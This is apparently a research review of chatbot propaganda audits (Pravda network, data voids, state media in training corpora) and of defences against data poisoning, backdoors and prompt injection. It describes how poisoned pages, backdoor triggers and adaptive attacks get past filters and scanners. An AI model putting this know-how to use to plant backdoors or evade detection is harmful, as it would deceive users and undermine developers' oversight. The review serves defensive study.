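Auditors can also look at the sources a chatbot cites. A link to a page is good evidence that the system retrieved it, but the model may have taken the claim from another page or from its weights. A missing link does not rule out retrieval. For example, the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5 searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations.

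The fourth test checks for memorised text by giving a base model the opening of an article to continue. If the model reproduces the rest almost word for word, and the wording is too distinctive to guess, the article or a copy of it was in the training data. Failure to reproduce it is much weaker evidence that the article was absent, because models mostly memorise text that is repeated many times in their training data. A model can also learn the gist of a claim without memorising any article that makes it, and a model that has memorised an article may still answer that its claim is false when a user asks.

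### The Pravda network and the 33% figure

The best-known case is Pravda, a network of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers and officials. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Hardly anyone reads them, and one of its English sites averaged 955 visitors a month. The nonprofit concluded that the network was probably designed to influence AI models, and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

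The dispute over whether this works began with NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and sells its data to AI developers, chose 15 false claims the network had spread. It put each one to ten chatbots as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the claim, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% did neither.

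Only 56 answers linked to Pravda articles containing false claims, and some of those answers debunked the claim. Of the 450 answers, 33.55%, or 151, repeated a claim, so at least 95 of those had no such link. Two of the ten chatbots never cite sources, which explains some of the missing links. The other unlinked answers may have drawn on other websites or training data, or repeated a false premise in the question.

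Where the chatbots cited Pravda, the dates suggest that they found the articles through live retrieval. One chatbot cited a Pravda article of 20 February 2025 to support the claim that Ukrainian fighters had burned an effigy of Donald Trump. NewsGuard published its findings about two weeks later, far too soon for a developer to have collected the article, trained a model on it and released the model.

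NewsGuard opened its report by accusing the network of infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data". Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) and the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* both presented this as a claim about training data. NewsGuard was partly responsible for the mistake, because a later passage of its report explains grooming as saturating training data with false text. But the audit contains no test that could detect an effect of training.

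### The data-void explanation

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reported much lower rates. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, asking each chatbot every question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four (8%) linked to Pravda, but only four of those used the link to support the false claim.

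The links were concentrated on obscure subjects.

| Questions | Answers | Answers linking to Pravda |
|---|---|---|
| Five adapted from NewsGuard's audit | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Five matching very specific Pravda stories | 160 | 20 (13%) |
| Three on widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |

Alyukov and colleagues argue that if grooming had worked, chatbots would have linked to propaganda in answers to all kinds of questions. They attribute the links to data voids. On their account, users see the propaganda only when they ask a highly specific question about a poorly covered subject and the chatbot's safeguards fail.

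They also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts or its coding scheme, for using obscure prompts designed to get round safety filters, and for not separating claims the chatbot repeated from claims it flagged. The last objection is partly right. NewsGuard counted answers as misinformation even if they urged caution, but it put answers that refuted the claim in a separate category.

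Small changes in wording may explain much of the gap between 33% and 5%. NewsGuard asked why Ukraine's president had banned Truth Social, Trump's social network, and six of ten chatbots repeated the false claim that he had. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it. *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), an appendix to their study, reports that this prompt produced no links to Pravda. Timing may matter too, because the second audit took place about six weeks after NewsGuard had publicised the claims, and chatbots could by then find pages debunking them. In an informal check published that November by UTS (2025), an Australian university, ChatGPT and Copilot dismissed both the Truth Social claim and the effigy claim and linked to fact-checkers.

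Data voids explain the links better than the false answers. Of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, 17 did not link to Pravda. Gemini gave 14 of the 21, although Copilot supplied nearly all the Pravda links. Alyukov and colleagues could not rule out that some models had hallucinated, though they thought it unlikely because several chatbots failed on the same questions. Links also cannot show whether grooming through training has worked, because a claim that a model learned in training would leave no link.

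NewsGuard's position is also closer to its critics' than the dispute suggests. *'Data Voids' Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*, by its co-chief executive Gordon Crovitz, had blamed the same gaps in reliable coverage. The closest thing to a reply is *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025), which appeared four months before the criticism. Sadeghi, who covers AI and foreign influence at NewsGuard, accepted that chatbots do well on heavily reported events and badly on obscure ones, but argued that propagandists exploit the gaps. After a Russian strike in January 2025, state media invented a Danish pilot called Jepp Hansen and reported that the strike had killed him. Several chatbots repeated the story because honest outlets had no reason to write about a man who did not exist.

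Alyukov and colleagues doubt that Pravda targets data voids, because it translates material in bulk whether or not Western media have covered the subject. But a network that publishes millions of articles will fill some voids without aiming at them. Manipulation may be the reason a false page exists even when a data void is the reason it reaches the chatbot's context, so evidence for one is not evidence against the other.

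### Why later audits report such different rates

*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), counted cited sources instead of false claims. Four chatbots answered 15 questions about the war in Ukraine in each of five languages. Of the 300 answers, 18% cited Russian state media or other sources attributed to the Russian state. The rate was 11% for neutral questions, 18% for biased ones and 24% for those that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view. Only two links in the audit led to Pravda.

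These are counts of citations, and an answer may cite a Russian outlet to contradict it. The counts can also miss Russian articles reposted on other sites. For one request about Ukrainian war crimes, made in three languages, ChatGPT cited an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT that an Azerbaijani site had reposted.

In December 2025, NewsGuard's *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian ‘Infection’* (2025) reported a rate of 20% for ten leading chatbots on 30 prompts about Russian false claims. The think tank Demos then tested five models on claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda organisation under EU sanctions. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), about one in six of the 3,000 answers supported or amplified the claims, another 31% used them without naming their source, and 52% refuted them.

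GDI chose subjects that pro-Kremlin sites promote and mainstream media ignore. One was Russia's supposed capture of the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which the Russian defence ministry had announced in July 2026. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each gave 128 answers about contested or false claims, and about 70% of them repeated the claim, including answers that attributed it to Russia or cast doubt on it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it (about 20% of all its answers), and Mistral did so in 48% (about 34% of all its answers). When GDI asked Mistral about Volnoye eight times, the answers ranged from a flat yes to a statement that no evidence existed.

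The largest audit, Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), found much less propaganda. Its system generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from news about Ukraine, put them to five models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10% of the answers to questions about Kremlin narratives agreed with those narratives, and the rate was lower still for ordinary questions about Ukraine. No model did best on every measure. Gemini did not cite Kremlin domains, Claude almost always corrected the Kremlin's version, and ChatGPT rarely agreed with it.

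| Audit | Questions | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false claims, three wordings each | repeated the claim, even with a caveat | 34% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 questions, mostly obscure | supported the claim | 5% |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | 15 questions in five languages | cited a Russian state-attributed source | 18% |
| Demos, July 2026 | claims from one sanctioned organisation | supported or amplified the claim | about 17% |
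| GDI, October 2026 | subjects chosen as data voids | repeated the claim, even if doubted | 70% and 71% |
| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | thousands generated from propaganda | agreed with the Kremlin narrative | under 10% |

Greene and Shapiro say earlier audits overstated the problem mainly because they were too small. A small sample makes an estimate less precise, but it doesn't by itself push the estimate up. *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (2026), their preprint of the same study, makes the more convincing criticism that earlier auditors did not explain how they chose their questions. An audit that looks only in data voids will find high rates, as GDI's did, while one that samples more widely will find low ones, and both can be accurate for their own questions.

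### Pravda pages in Common Crawl

The audits so far mostly tested products that search the web. To look for effects on training, *Pravda in the pipeline*, from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), searched Common Crawl in 2026 and tested a base model. The archive held 37 pages from Pravda's English-language site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The site's sitemap makes copying easy by leading crawlers to its articles.

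Those pages are in the archive, but they may not have been used to train any model, because that also depends on each developer's filters, which DFRLab could not observe. DFRLab's statement that the pages have already compromised AI training data therefore goes further than its evidence. DFRLab also cites the 250-document result, but that result concerned a backdoor that makes a model output nonsense, not false claims.

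Russian state media had already contributed far more pages to open corpora than Pravda has. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, found 8.26 million English pages from Russian state outlets in FineWeb, which covers crawls from 2013 to 2025. That is about 200 times DFRLab's count for Pravda, even after FineWeb's filtering. Some of the pages are repeat copies from different crawls, but Pravda mostly republishes what these outlets write, so much of its message was in open corpora before the network began.

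DFRLab ran text-completion tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. When researchers gave the model the opening of a January 2023 RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, it completed the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023.

The model could not reproduce text from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to the Russian influence operation Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl had nearly 10,000 of its pages. Meta's filters may have removed them, or the model may have trained on them without memorising them, since 10,000 different pages that each appear once are harder to memorise than one page that appears 17 times. DFRLab's test cannot tell which explanation is right, but it does show that the number of archived pages is a poor guide to what a model will reproduce.

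Glassbridge is a group of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media under other names. Many of its sites load articles through a script. Common Crawl doesn't run scripts, so DFRLab found no article text in the copies it checked. An agent that opens the same pages in a browser could still read the articles. Press releases on Glassbridge sites loaded without scripts, and Llama reproduced one, about a Chinese documentary on the Iraq War, nearly word for word.

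DFRLab could not test Pravda in the same way because Llama's knowledge cutoff is December 2023 and most of the network's articles appeared later. If Llama failed to complete one of those articles, that would only confirm that it had never seen the text. A proper test would need a large base model trained on text from 2025, and companies seldom release base models of that size. It would also need passages that are unique to Pravda. If a model completed an article that the network had copied from RT, the researchers could not tell which site had supplied it.

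### State media and the training route

The strongest evidence that published propaganda changes models through training comes from media that states openly control. For *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues searched CulturaX, an open training corpus built partly from Common Crawl, for articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found more than 3.1 million matching documents, 1.64% of those in Chinese, and the share was much higher among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions. Commercial models could also complete distinctive phrases from such articles.

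Waight and colleagues then tested the effect by giving an open model additional pretraining. Its answers about China's leaders and institutions became most favourable after training on state-scripted news, less so after other state media, and least after ordinary Chinese web text. Retrieval could not have caused the change, and extra training in Chinese does not fully explain it, because ordinary Chinese text had a smaller effect. Commercial models also gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English, which is consistent with the experiment, though the companies' post-training may also contribute to that difference.

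Solomon Messing, a co-author, repeated the main studies on current models and published the results on the solomonmg website. The newer models completed state-media phrases far more often than the older ones. They also completed ordinary Chinese web text more often, so most of the increase probably reflects better memorization in general. The political difference between languages remained.

Data voids can exist in training data as well as in search results. Li and colleagues found that state media supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb's multilingual companion and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones, compared with well under 1% of English pages. Among English pages from state-owned or state-funded media, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Part of that rise comes from a 2025 reclassification of American broadcasters, but under the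 2022 classification the share still rose from 33% to 82%. Li and colleagues attribute the latest jump to independent publishers increasingly blocking crawlers while controlled outlets still allow them.

### Two invented facts

In February 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing a page for his own website about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. He ranked himself first, citing a South Dakota contest that never took place. He told Scientific American (*The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*) that he was following a tip that people were already manipulating chatbots this way. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, the Gemini app and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the ranking, but Claude did not.

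Poisoned training data cannot explain what Germain saw, because a day is far too short to train and release a model, whereas a search system can index a new page in hours. When some chatbots suggested that the page might be a joke, Germain added a line denying that it was satire, and for a while they seemed to take it more seriously. The edit could only have had that effect if the systems were reading the page again. The security writer Bruce Schneier nevertheless reported the stunt under the title *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026) and wrote that creating a website is all it takes to poison training data.

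The subject was also close to a perfect data void. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* pointed out that Google's figures showed almost no searches for it, so one page could easily dominate the results. News coverage of the hoax then filled the void. By 25 February, a commenter on Schneier's blog was quoting an answer from the chatbot Grok that called the article deliberately fake.

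Germain's page may still enter a training corpus, but so may the more numerous articles explaining that he made the contest up. Calling the original effect training-data poisoning suggests the wrong remedy, because taking down the page or removing it from the search index would have stopped the answers without changing the model.

Timing is weaker evidence of the route for bixonimania, an invented disease planted online in a case that ran from 2024 to 2026. A chatbot that described the disease within days of its first appearance must have retrieved it, as chatbots did with the hot dog ranking. By 2026, a newer model could have learned about it in training, retrieved it, or both. Auditors therefore cannot tell which route produced a 2026 answer unless they repeat the question with search off.

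An invented name suits that test because it should not occur in older documents. The auditor would still need a second made-up disease as a control, since a model may describe any plausible medical term. A model could also know the name bixonimania from articles exposing the hoax, so the auditor would have to check whether the model describes the disease as real.

### What audits can and cannot establish about cause

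An audit can measure how often a product gives false answers to a particular set of questions on a particular date. If the false claim is newer than the model's training data, the audit can also rule out pretraining as the source. NewsGuard, Alyukov and colleagues, and ISD did not report a comparison with search switched off, so for older claims their results don't show whether the false answers came from training or live retrieval. ISD acknowledged that it had too little access to data to judge whether grooming was happening on a large scale. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026) limited its study to citations because they can be measured, whereas bias has no universal standard.

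Identifying the route would still not identify the page responsible. Pravda copies its material, so a chatbot that cites Pravda might have found the same claim elsewhere. Sadeghi reported that in NewsGuard's May 2025 audit some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda but still repeated Russian claims from other sites. Similarly, when GDI blocked 191 sites from Claude's searches, those sites almost disappeared from the results, but about as many answers agreed with the claims as before, in a sample of only 34.

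Controlled experiments can isolate a cause by changing one thing at a time. Waight isolated the effect of training through extra pretraining. Li and colleagues isolated the effect of retrieval by giving four models different collections of state media and asking who owned 251 disputed territories. Each model's answers moved towards the claims of the country whose media it was given, although its weights stayed the same. The models were mostly from 2024, and newer ones may be less easily influenced. Neither experiment changed both training and retrieval, so it remains unclear whether a model trained on a government's view is also more easily influenced by a retrieved page that repeats it.

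An audit that finds a false answer cannot show that anyone planned it, so motive requires different evidence. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist based in Moscow, told a meeting there in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". His statement is evidence of an ambition, but Alyukov and colleagues warn that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence.

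Audits also don't show how many people receive such answers. Auditors choose the questions, and only the companies know how often users ask about Volnoye or a ban on Truth Social. Alyukov and colleagues have asked the companies to publish aggregated data on how people use their chatbots. Researchers could then weight the high rates in data voids and the low rates elsewhere by how many people ask each kind of question.

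## Tests of defences for training data and for retrieval

A defence can act on text before a model trains on it, on the trained model, or on a page as a system retrieves it. Judging a defence requires knowing how much poison it stops, how much clean material it blocks by mistake, and whether it still works once attackers know about it. Published tests seldom include all three results, and some proposed defences are still untested.

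### Hashes and snapshot timing

Some image datasets are lists of links instead of files, so someone who buys an expired domain can replace an image long after the list is published. Carlini and colleagues proposed preventing this with cryptographic hashes, and six of the datasets now offer this check as an option. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the code. The dataset's maker publishes the hash of every original image, and the download program discards any file whose hash doesn't match.

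An exact hash works even against an attacker who knows about it, but it also rejects many harmless images. Carlini and colleagues had the original files from a 2018 download of 3.3 million images. Of these, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. A strict check would discard 62% of the images still available. Even resizing an image changes its hash. A looser type of hash tolerates small changes, but attackers can fool it. No hash helps if the image was already malicious when the dataset's maker first collected it.

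Carlini and colleagues proposed two defences against malicious edits timed just before a Wikipedia snapshot. The first is to copy articles in random order over 24 hours. Editors take about 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism, so a malicious edit made at a random moment would have roughly a 2.5 in 24 chance of being live when the article was copied. This would protect about 90% of articles. The second is to hold each snapshot for a day and apply the corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. Editors undo about 50% of vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the share of vandalism left in the snapshot would fall from 50% to 10%.

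These estimates come from Wikipedia's edit history, not from testing a snapshot made in a new way. They would be too optimistic if attackers used several accounts to restore their edits, picked articles that few people watch, or made changes too subtle for moderators to notice.

Hashes and delays are hard to apply to Common Crawl, which has no moderators and no trusted original to compare a page with. An ordinary web page may also change completely between crawls for legitimate reasons. Carlini and colleagues suggest that developers could trust only content that appears on many different sites. They did not test this, and it would favour networks such as Pravda that copy the same article across many sites.

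### Proposals for planted comments

Graf and colleagues have proposed three changes to data curation, all aimed at comments that attackers leave on other people's sites. They have not tested any of these changes.

The most direct defence is comment-aware extraction, in which the program that extracts a page's text either drops the comments or filters them separately. If this removed 90% of planted comments (a hypothetical rate), an attacker who wanted 250 of them in the corpus would have to try 1.9 million pages instead of 190,000. It would also remove genuine discussion, which on a technical forum may be the most useful part of the page.

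Provenance-aware filtering would give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker could post on about 3.4% of crawled pages, so the filter would affect roughly that share. It would reduce the weight of the articles on those pages as well as the comments.

The third proposal is to compare successive crawls of a page and treat the page as riskier if new comments have appeared. However, most new comments are harmless, and a crawler has no earlier version to compare the first time it visits a page.

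Changing website software may be easier. WordPress runs 85.2% of the pages with comments in Graf and colleagues' data, so a change to its default settings, such as requiring an account, could close many comment forms at once. This too is only a proposal. None of these measures would affect the Larkwell page, because its seller owns the site and doesn't need to post a comment.

### Scoring documents for poison

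A more general defence would score every document and remove those that look poisoned. Public pipelines have no filter built for this purpose, but Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested whether the pipelines' quality filters remove poisoned texts. They took the poisoned texts from three published attacks, paired each with its clean original and ran both through several filters and complete pipelines. The survival rates of poisoned and clean texts never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points, and in one attack the poisoned texts sometimes survived more often.

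Classifiers trained to recognise good writing did no better against Poison Fountain, the service that generates deliberately wrong text. FineWeb-Edu's classifier, which rates educational value, gave this text an average score of 1.21, compared with 1.14 for ordinary FineWeb pages. DCLM-baseline's classifier, used alone, would have kept 42.6% of it, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from the raw crawl. The text resembles technical documentation, and neither classifier checks facts. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also asked six language models to find the errors. The models' agreement with human reviewers ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The reviewers' agreement with one another was 0.92.

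Filters can catch poison that reads badly. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2025) ran a standard quality classifier on their own poisoned texts, and it rated every one as low quality. They had not tried to disguise these texts, and they expect attackers could make them harder to detect. The 100% detection rate is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of clean documents the same classifier rejects.

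Tests on fine-tuning data, which is far smaller and easier to inspect than a pretraining corpus, give similar results. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested two filters, one that flags improbable text and one that flags examples the model predicts badly. Both caught few poisoned examples when set to flag at most 5% of clean ones. The model predicted nearly all the poisoned examples better than the clean ones, so reversing the second filter would have exposed them, but a defender would have to know in advance to do this. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge mostly found no poisoned examples, and the best setting still missed most of them.

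Hu and colleagues point out that a filter for pretraining data would need an extremely high detection rate. Their main experiments used about 500,000 poisoned documents. A filter that removed 99.5% of them would leave 2,500, and their largest agent still occasionally ran the attacker's command when trained on that many.

False alarms are less of a problem at this stage. Suppose a classifier found every poisoned document but also flagged 1% of clean ones. In Dolma 3's final mix of 3.15 billion documents, it would discard about 31.5 million clean documents to remove 250 poisoned ones. A developer might well accept this, since ordinary filters already discard most of the web. The loss would matter more if the discarded documents were mainly of one kind, such as technical documentation or articles about AI security.

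### Searching a trained model for a backdoor

If poison gets through, the developer can still look for its effects in the finished model. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They assume a defender who knows what kind of bad behaviour to look for and has the model's weights, but not the training data or a clean copy of the model.

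The most successful method tried about 24,000 candidate triggers on roughly 150 prompts and ranked them by how often the bad behaviour followed. It ranked the real trigger first in 14 of 28 cases and among the top three in 17. However, the researchers had added the real trigger to the list and inserted every candidate where the trigger belonged, so the test shows only that the method can recognise a trigger already on its list. Three methods that had to construct a trigger from scratch never recovered the real one, and instead found strings that would make almost any model misbehave.

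False hits were common on models that were easy to manipulate. In one case, 97% of random candidates produced the bad behaviour, so the real trigger's first-place ranking was meaningless. Hughes and colleagues could remove most false hits with a second test that measures how a candidate changes the link between the model's weights and its behaviour.

Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner searches for backdoor triggers without needing a list of candidates. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it tries to make the model reproduce poisoned examples it has memorised, then looks for strings that recur in them. In tests on models of up to 14 billion parameters, it recovered a working trigger from most of the six models that had a backdoor for inserting insecure code. Its weakness is that it relies on memorised text. *Detecting Hidden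 Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that only one of 512 unprompted texts from a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter was related to the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues add that the scanner assumes the trigger is a fixed phrase at the start of the prompt.

Other methods inspect the weights without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, in two models with fewer than 400 million parameters each. When the attack was adapted to the method, the trigger no longer ranked first overall, although some individual parts of the weights still revealed it.

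In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), a language model read a one-page summary of how fine-tuning had changed another model. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates (85%) and 7 of 320 clean ones (2.2%). At those rates, if one update in a hundred contained a backdoor, only about 28% of the flags would be correct, but they would still be useful if a person could check each one. When the instructions described the harmful change as intended, the language model flagged only one of the 47 backdoored updates.

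A defender without access to a model's weights can look for a backdoor by repeatedly feeding the model's outputs back to it as inputs. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports that this method found a trigger in 2.16% of attempts and raised false alarms in 0.17% of attempts on clean models. Results varied widely between models. The method found a trigger in 7.0% of attempts with Qwen-3, but with Llama-3.2 it found one trigger in 190 attempts and raised two false alarms in 193 attempts on the clean version.

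All these detection rates come from backdoors that researchers added to an existing model, usually with far more concentrated poison than a web attacker could supply. In *ToxScreen*, poison made up 1% to 10% of the fine-tuning examples. Comparing a model before and after an update is also harder when the poison is scattered throughout pretraining, because no clean earlier version exists. Searching for triggers cannot detect belief manipulation, which has no trigger, so auditors have to ask the model about the affected subject.

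### Removing a backdoor with further training

Developers can also try to remove a backdoor through further training, but ordinary training on clean data is unreliable. The backdoor in Hu's largest agent survived all three stages of post-training.

Clean training can even make a backdoor harder to find. Souly and colleagues tested their poisoned models on inputs containing something close to the trigger. Poisoning made the models behave worse on these inputs. Further clean pretraining quickly restored this behaviour almost completely, but the response to the real trigger faded only slowly. The model would therefore look repaired to a defender who tested only similar triggers.

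Pruning, which deletes parts of the network, worked on only some of the backdoors in *ToxScreen*. Deleting half of the attention heads, one of the network's main components, cut the success rate of backdoors for harmful requests from about 21% to 10%, but the models also lost about a quarter of their score on a general knowledge test. Backdoors that made answers more negative weakened no faster than the model's general ability. With 90% of the network removed, these backdoors became more effective, even though knowledge scores had fallen to chance.

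Unlearning tries to remove a backdoor by training the model on the trigger followed by normal text, which usually requires knowing the trigger. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) investigates whether training out known backdoors can also weaken unknown ones. The researchers planted eight backdoors in Qwen3 and Llama 3 models by continuing their pretraining. They also used Gaperon, which already had language-switching backdoors from its original pretraining and so more closely resembles a victim of web poisoning. Targeted latent adversarial training instead trains a model to behave well while its internal signals are disturbed. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that this improved the removal of unknown backdoors in the models tested, but does not claim that it guarantees removal.

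### Blocking sites and detecting injected instructions

The simplest defence at retrieval is a list of sites that the search tool must ignore. It reliably removes those sites but not necessarily their claims, as GDI's small test with Claude suggested. Other sites may carry the same material, and a newly registered domain won't be on the list. Blocking also removes any accurate pages on the listed sites.

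Injection classifiers search a page's text for instructions aimed at an AI system. In the tests of Claude models described earlier, safeguards stopped most attacks on a browser agent, but an attacker with 200 attempts still usually succeeded against an agent using a graphical interface. Converting a page to plain text also makes detection harder, because it removes signs that an instruction was hidden.

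*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on adaptive attackers, who know the defence and change their attack to suit it. The paper tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. In their original evaluations, most of these defences had kept attackers' success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. A low success rate for a fixed set of attacks is therefore weak evidence of protection.

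False alarms do more harm in retrieval than in pretraining, because the user may need the flagged page. If a classifier caught all of the roughly eight injected pages per million that Khodayari and colleagues found, but wrongly flagged 0.1% of clean pages, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms for every eight correct ones. If each alarm interrupted the task, users would soon learn to dismiss them.

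### Requiring several sources to agree

A classifier that looks for instructions cannot detect a false claim in ordinary prose. RobustRAG, which Xiang and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead limits how much influence any one page can have. The model answers the question once for each retrieved passage, using only that passage, and the system combines the answers by looking for words that enough of them share. Because the passages never appear together, an instruction in a poisoned passage cannot make the model disregard the others.

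A simplified version with whole answers as votes shows how the guarantee works. A user asks whether water filter jugs remove all lead, and the system retrieves ten passages. Before any attack, seven passages support "no", one supports "yes" and two don't address the question. The attacker then gets two poisoned passages into the results. In the worst case, they replace two of the seven that support "no":

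| Answer | Honest passages | Poisoned passages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Yes | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| No answer | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The correct answer still wins by five votes to three, whatever the poisoned passages contain. More generally, let *c* be the number of passages supporting the correct answer before the attack, *w* the number supporting the most popular wrong answer, and *m* the number of poisoned passages. The correct answer is safe if

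*c* − *m* > *w* + *m*, or equivalently *c* − *w* > 2*m*

Here 7 − 1 = 6, which is more than 4, so two poisoned passages cannot change the result. With three, the vote could tie at four each and the guarantee would fail. RobustRAG's actual calculation is more complicated because it combines words instead of complete answers, but its guarantee has the same form. For some questions, the calculation can prove that no attacker limited to a certain number of passages could prevent a correct answer.

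The guarantee does not help with a data void. If the user asks about the Larkwell and the only two passages that mention it are the seller's, "yes" wins by two votes to none. A rule requiring at least three votes would prevent this, but it would also block true claims that only one or two sites have published. The vote also relies on passages being independent, which copies of one article are not.

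Zhang, Xin and colleagues tested RobustRAG and six other defences in their 2025 benchmark. Two, InstructRAG and AstuteRAG, change how the model reasons about the retrieved passages. TrustRAG first removes groups of suspiciously similar passages, then has the model compare the rest with information from its training. The table gives results for GPT-4o-mini on the original Natural Questions collection. The first three numeric columns show how often the attack succeeded.

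| Defence | False passages | Injected instructions | True answer presented as outdated | Correct answers with no poison retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 94% | 88% | 99% |
| Rewording the question | 62% | 93% | 83% | 69% |
| Filter for improbable text | 60% | 94% | 89% | 96% |
| Filter for unusual embeddings | 61% | 94% | 89% | 96% |
| InstructRAG | 57% | 41% | 62% | 98% |
| AstuteRAG | 58% | 42% | 69% | 95% |
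| RobustRAG | 31% | 28% | 26% | 84% |
| TrustRAG | 5% | 3% | 4% | 82% |

The last column comes from the Phantom attack, which failed to get its passages retrieved on this collection. It therefore shows roughly how much each defence lowers accuracy when no poisoned passages are retrieved. RobustRAG and TrustRAG gave the best protection, but each lost at least 15 percentage points of accuracy. Most of RobustRAG's loss came from refusing to answer.

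RobustRAG faced much harsher conditions than its guarantee allows for in the test with false passages, because poison filled nearly all of the five places in the search results and left honest passages with almost no votes. It still halved the attack's success, perhaps because the model relied on its own knowledge when the combined answer was weak. TrustRAG may do less well in practice than its low rates suggest, since the benchmark did not adapt its attacks to each defence. An attacker who knew that TrustRAG removes similar passages would have a reason to avoid writing them. Zhang, Xin and colleagues also conclude that its protection is limited.

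### Limiting what a page can make an agent do

Developers can also train a model to treat instructions differently according to their source. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on conflicting instructions so that it would put the developer's above the user's and ignore commands in web pages and other outside content. The model became much more resistant to attacks, including types missing from its training, but it also refused some harmless requests. Models have become much more resistant since, but this training reduces the chance that a model will obey a planted command without eliminating it.

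Some system designs try to rule out prompt injection. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, which divides an agent's work between two models. One reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a program, so text on a web page cannot add a step to the plan. The other extracts information from untrusted pages but has no tools. The system records where each piece of information came from and checks a set of rules before any action that uses it.

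On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with this protection, compared with 84% for an agent without it. Somebody must also write the rules. CaMeL's guarantee covers the agent's actions, not the truth of what it reads. If a user asked the agent to buy the best jug for removing lead, the Larkwell page could not make it send money elsewhere, but the page's false claim could still lead it to choose the Larkwell.

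Hu and colleagues recommend similar controls against backdoors, including running the agent in an isolated environment, giving it as few permissions as possible and asking a person to approve risky commands. They argue that checking actions is more practical than cleaning the corpus, because a backdoored agent must eventually run its command whatever the trigger. They did not test any of these controls on their own poisoned agents.

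### Google's layered approach

Google combines several of these defences in Workspace, its office software that includes Gmail and Docs. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how the company keeps them up to date. Google collects new attacks from its own testers, automated testing, public sources, and outside researchers it pays for reports. Its staff reproduce each attack, and a system then generates variants for training and testing.

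The fastest layer is a set of fixed rules that clean up web addresses, restrict which tools the assistant may use one after another, and require the user to confirm certain actions. Staff can change these rules through a central configuration without retraining anything. The second layer consists of classifiers, which Google retrains on the generated variants and tests on examples held back from training. The third uses language models whose instructions staff revise as new attacks appear. Google also trains Gemini itself to ignore instructions in the material it reads.

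Google tests a new defence by simulating attacks on its products with the defence switched on and then off, which is a sound way to isolate its effect. But Gavish reports only that attacks on Gemini now succeed less often and that the defences have not made the model less efficient. He gives neither success rates nor false-alarm rates, so outsiders cannot tell how much each layer of defence contributes.

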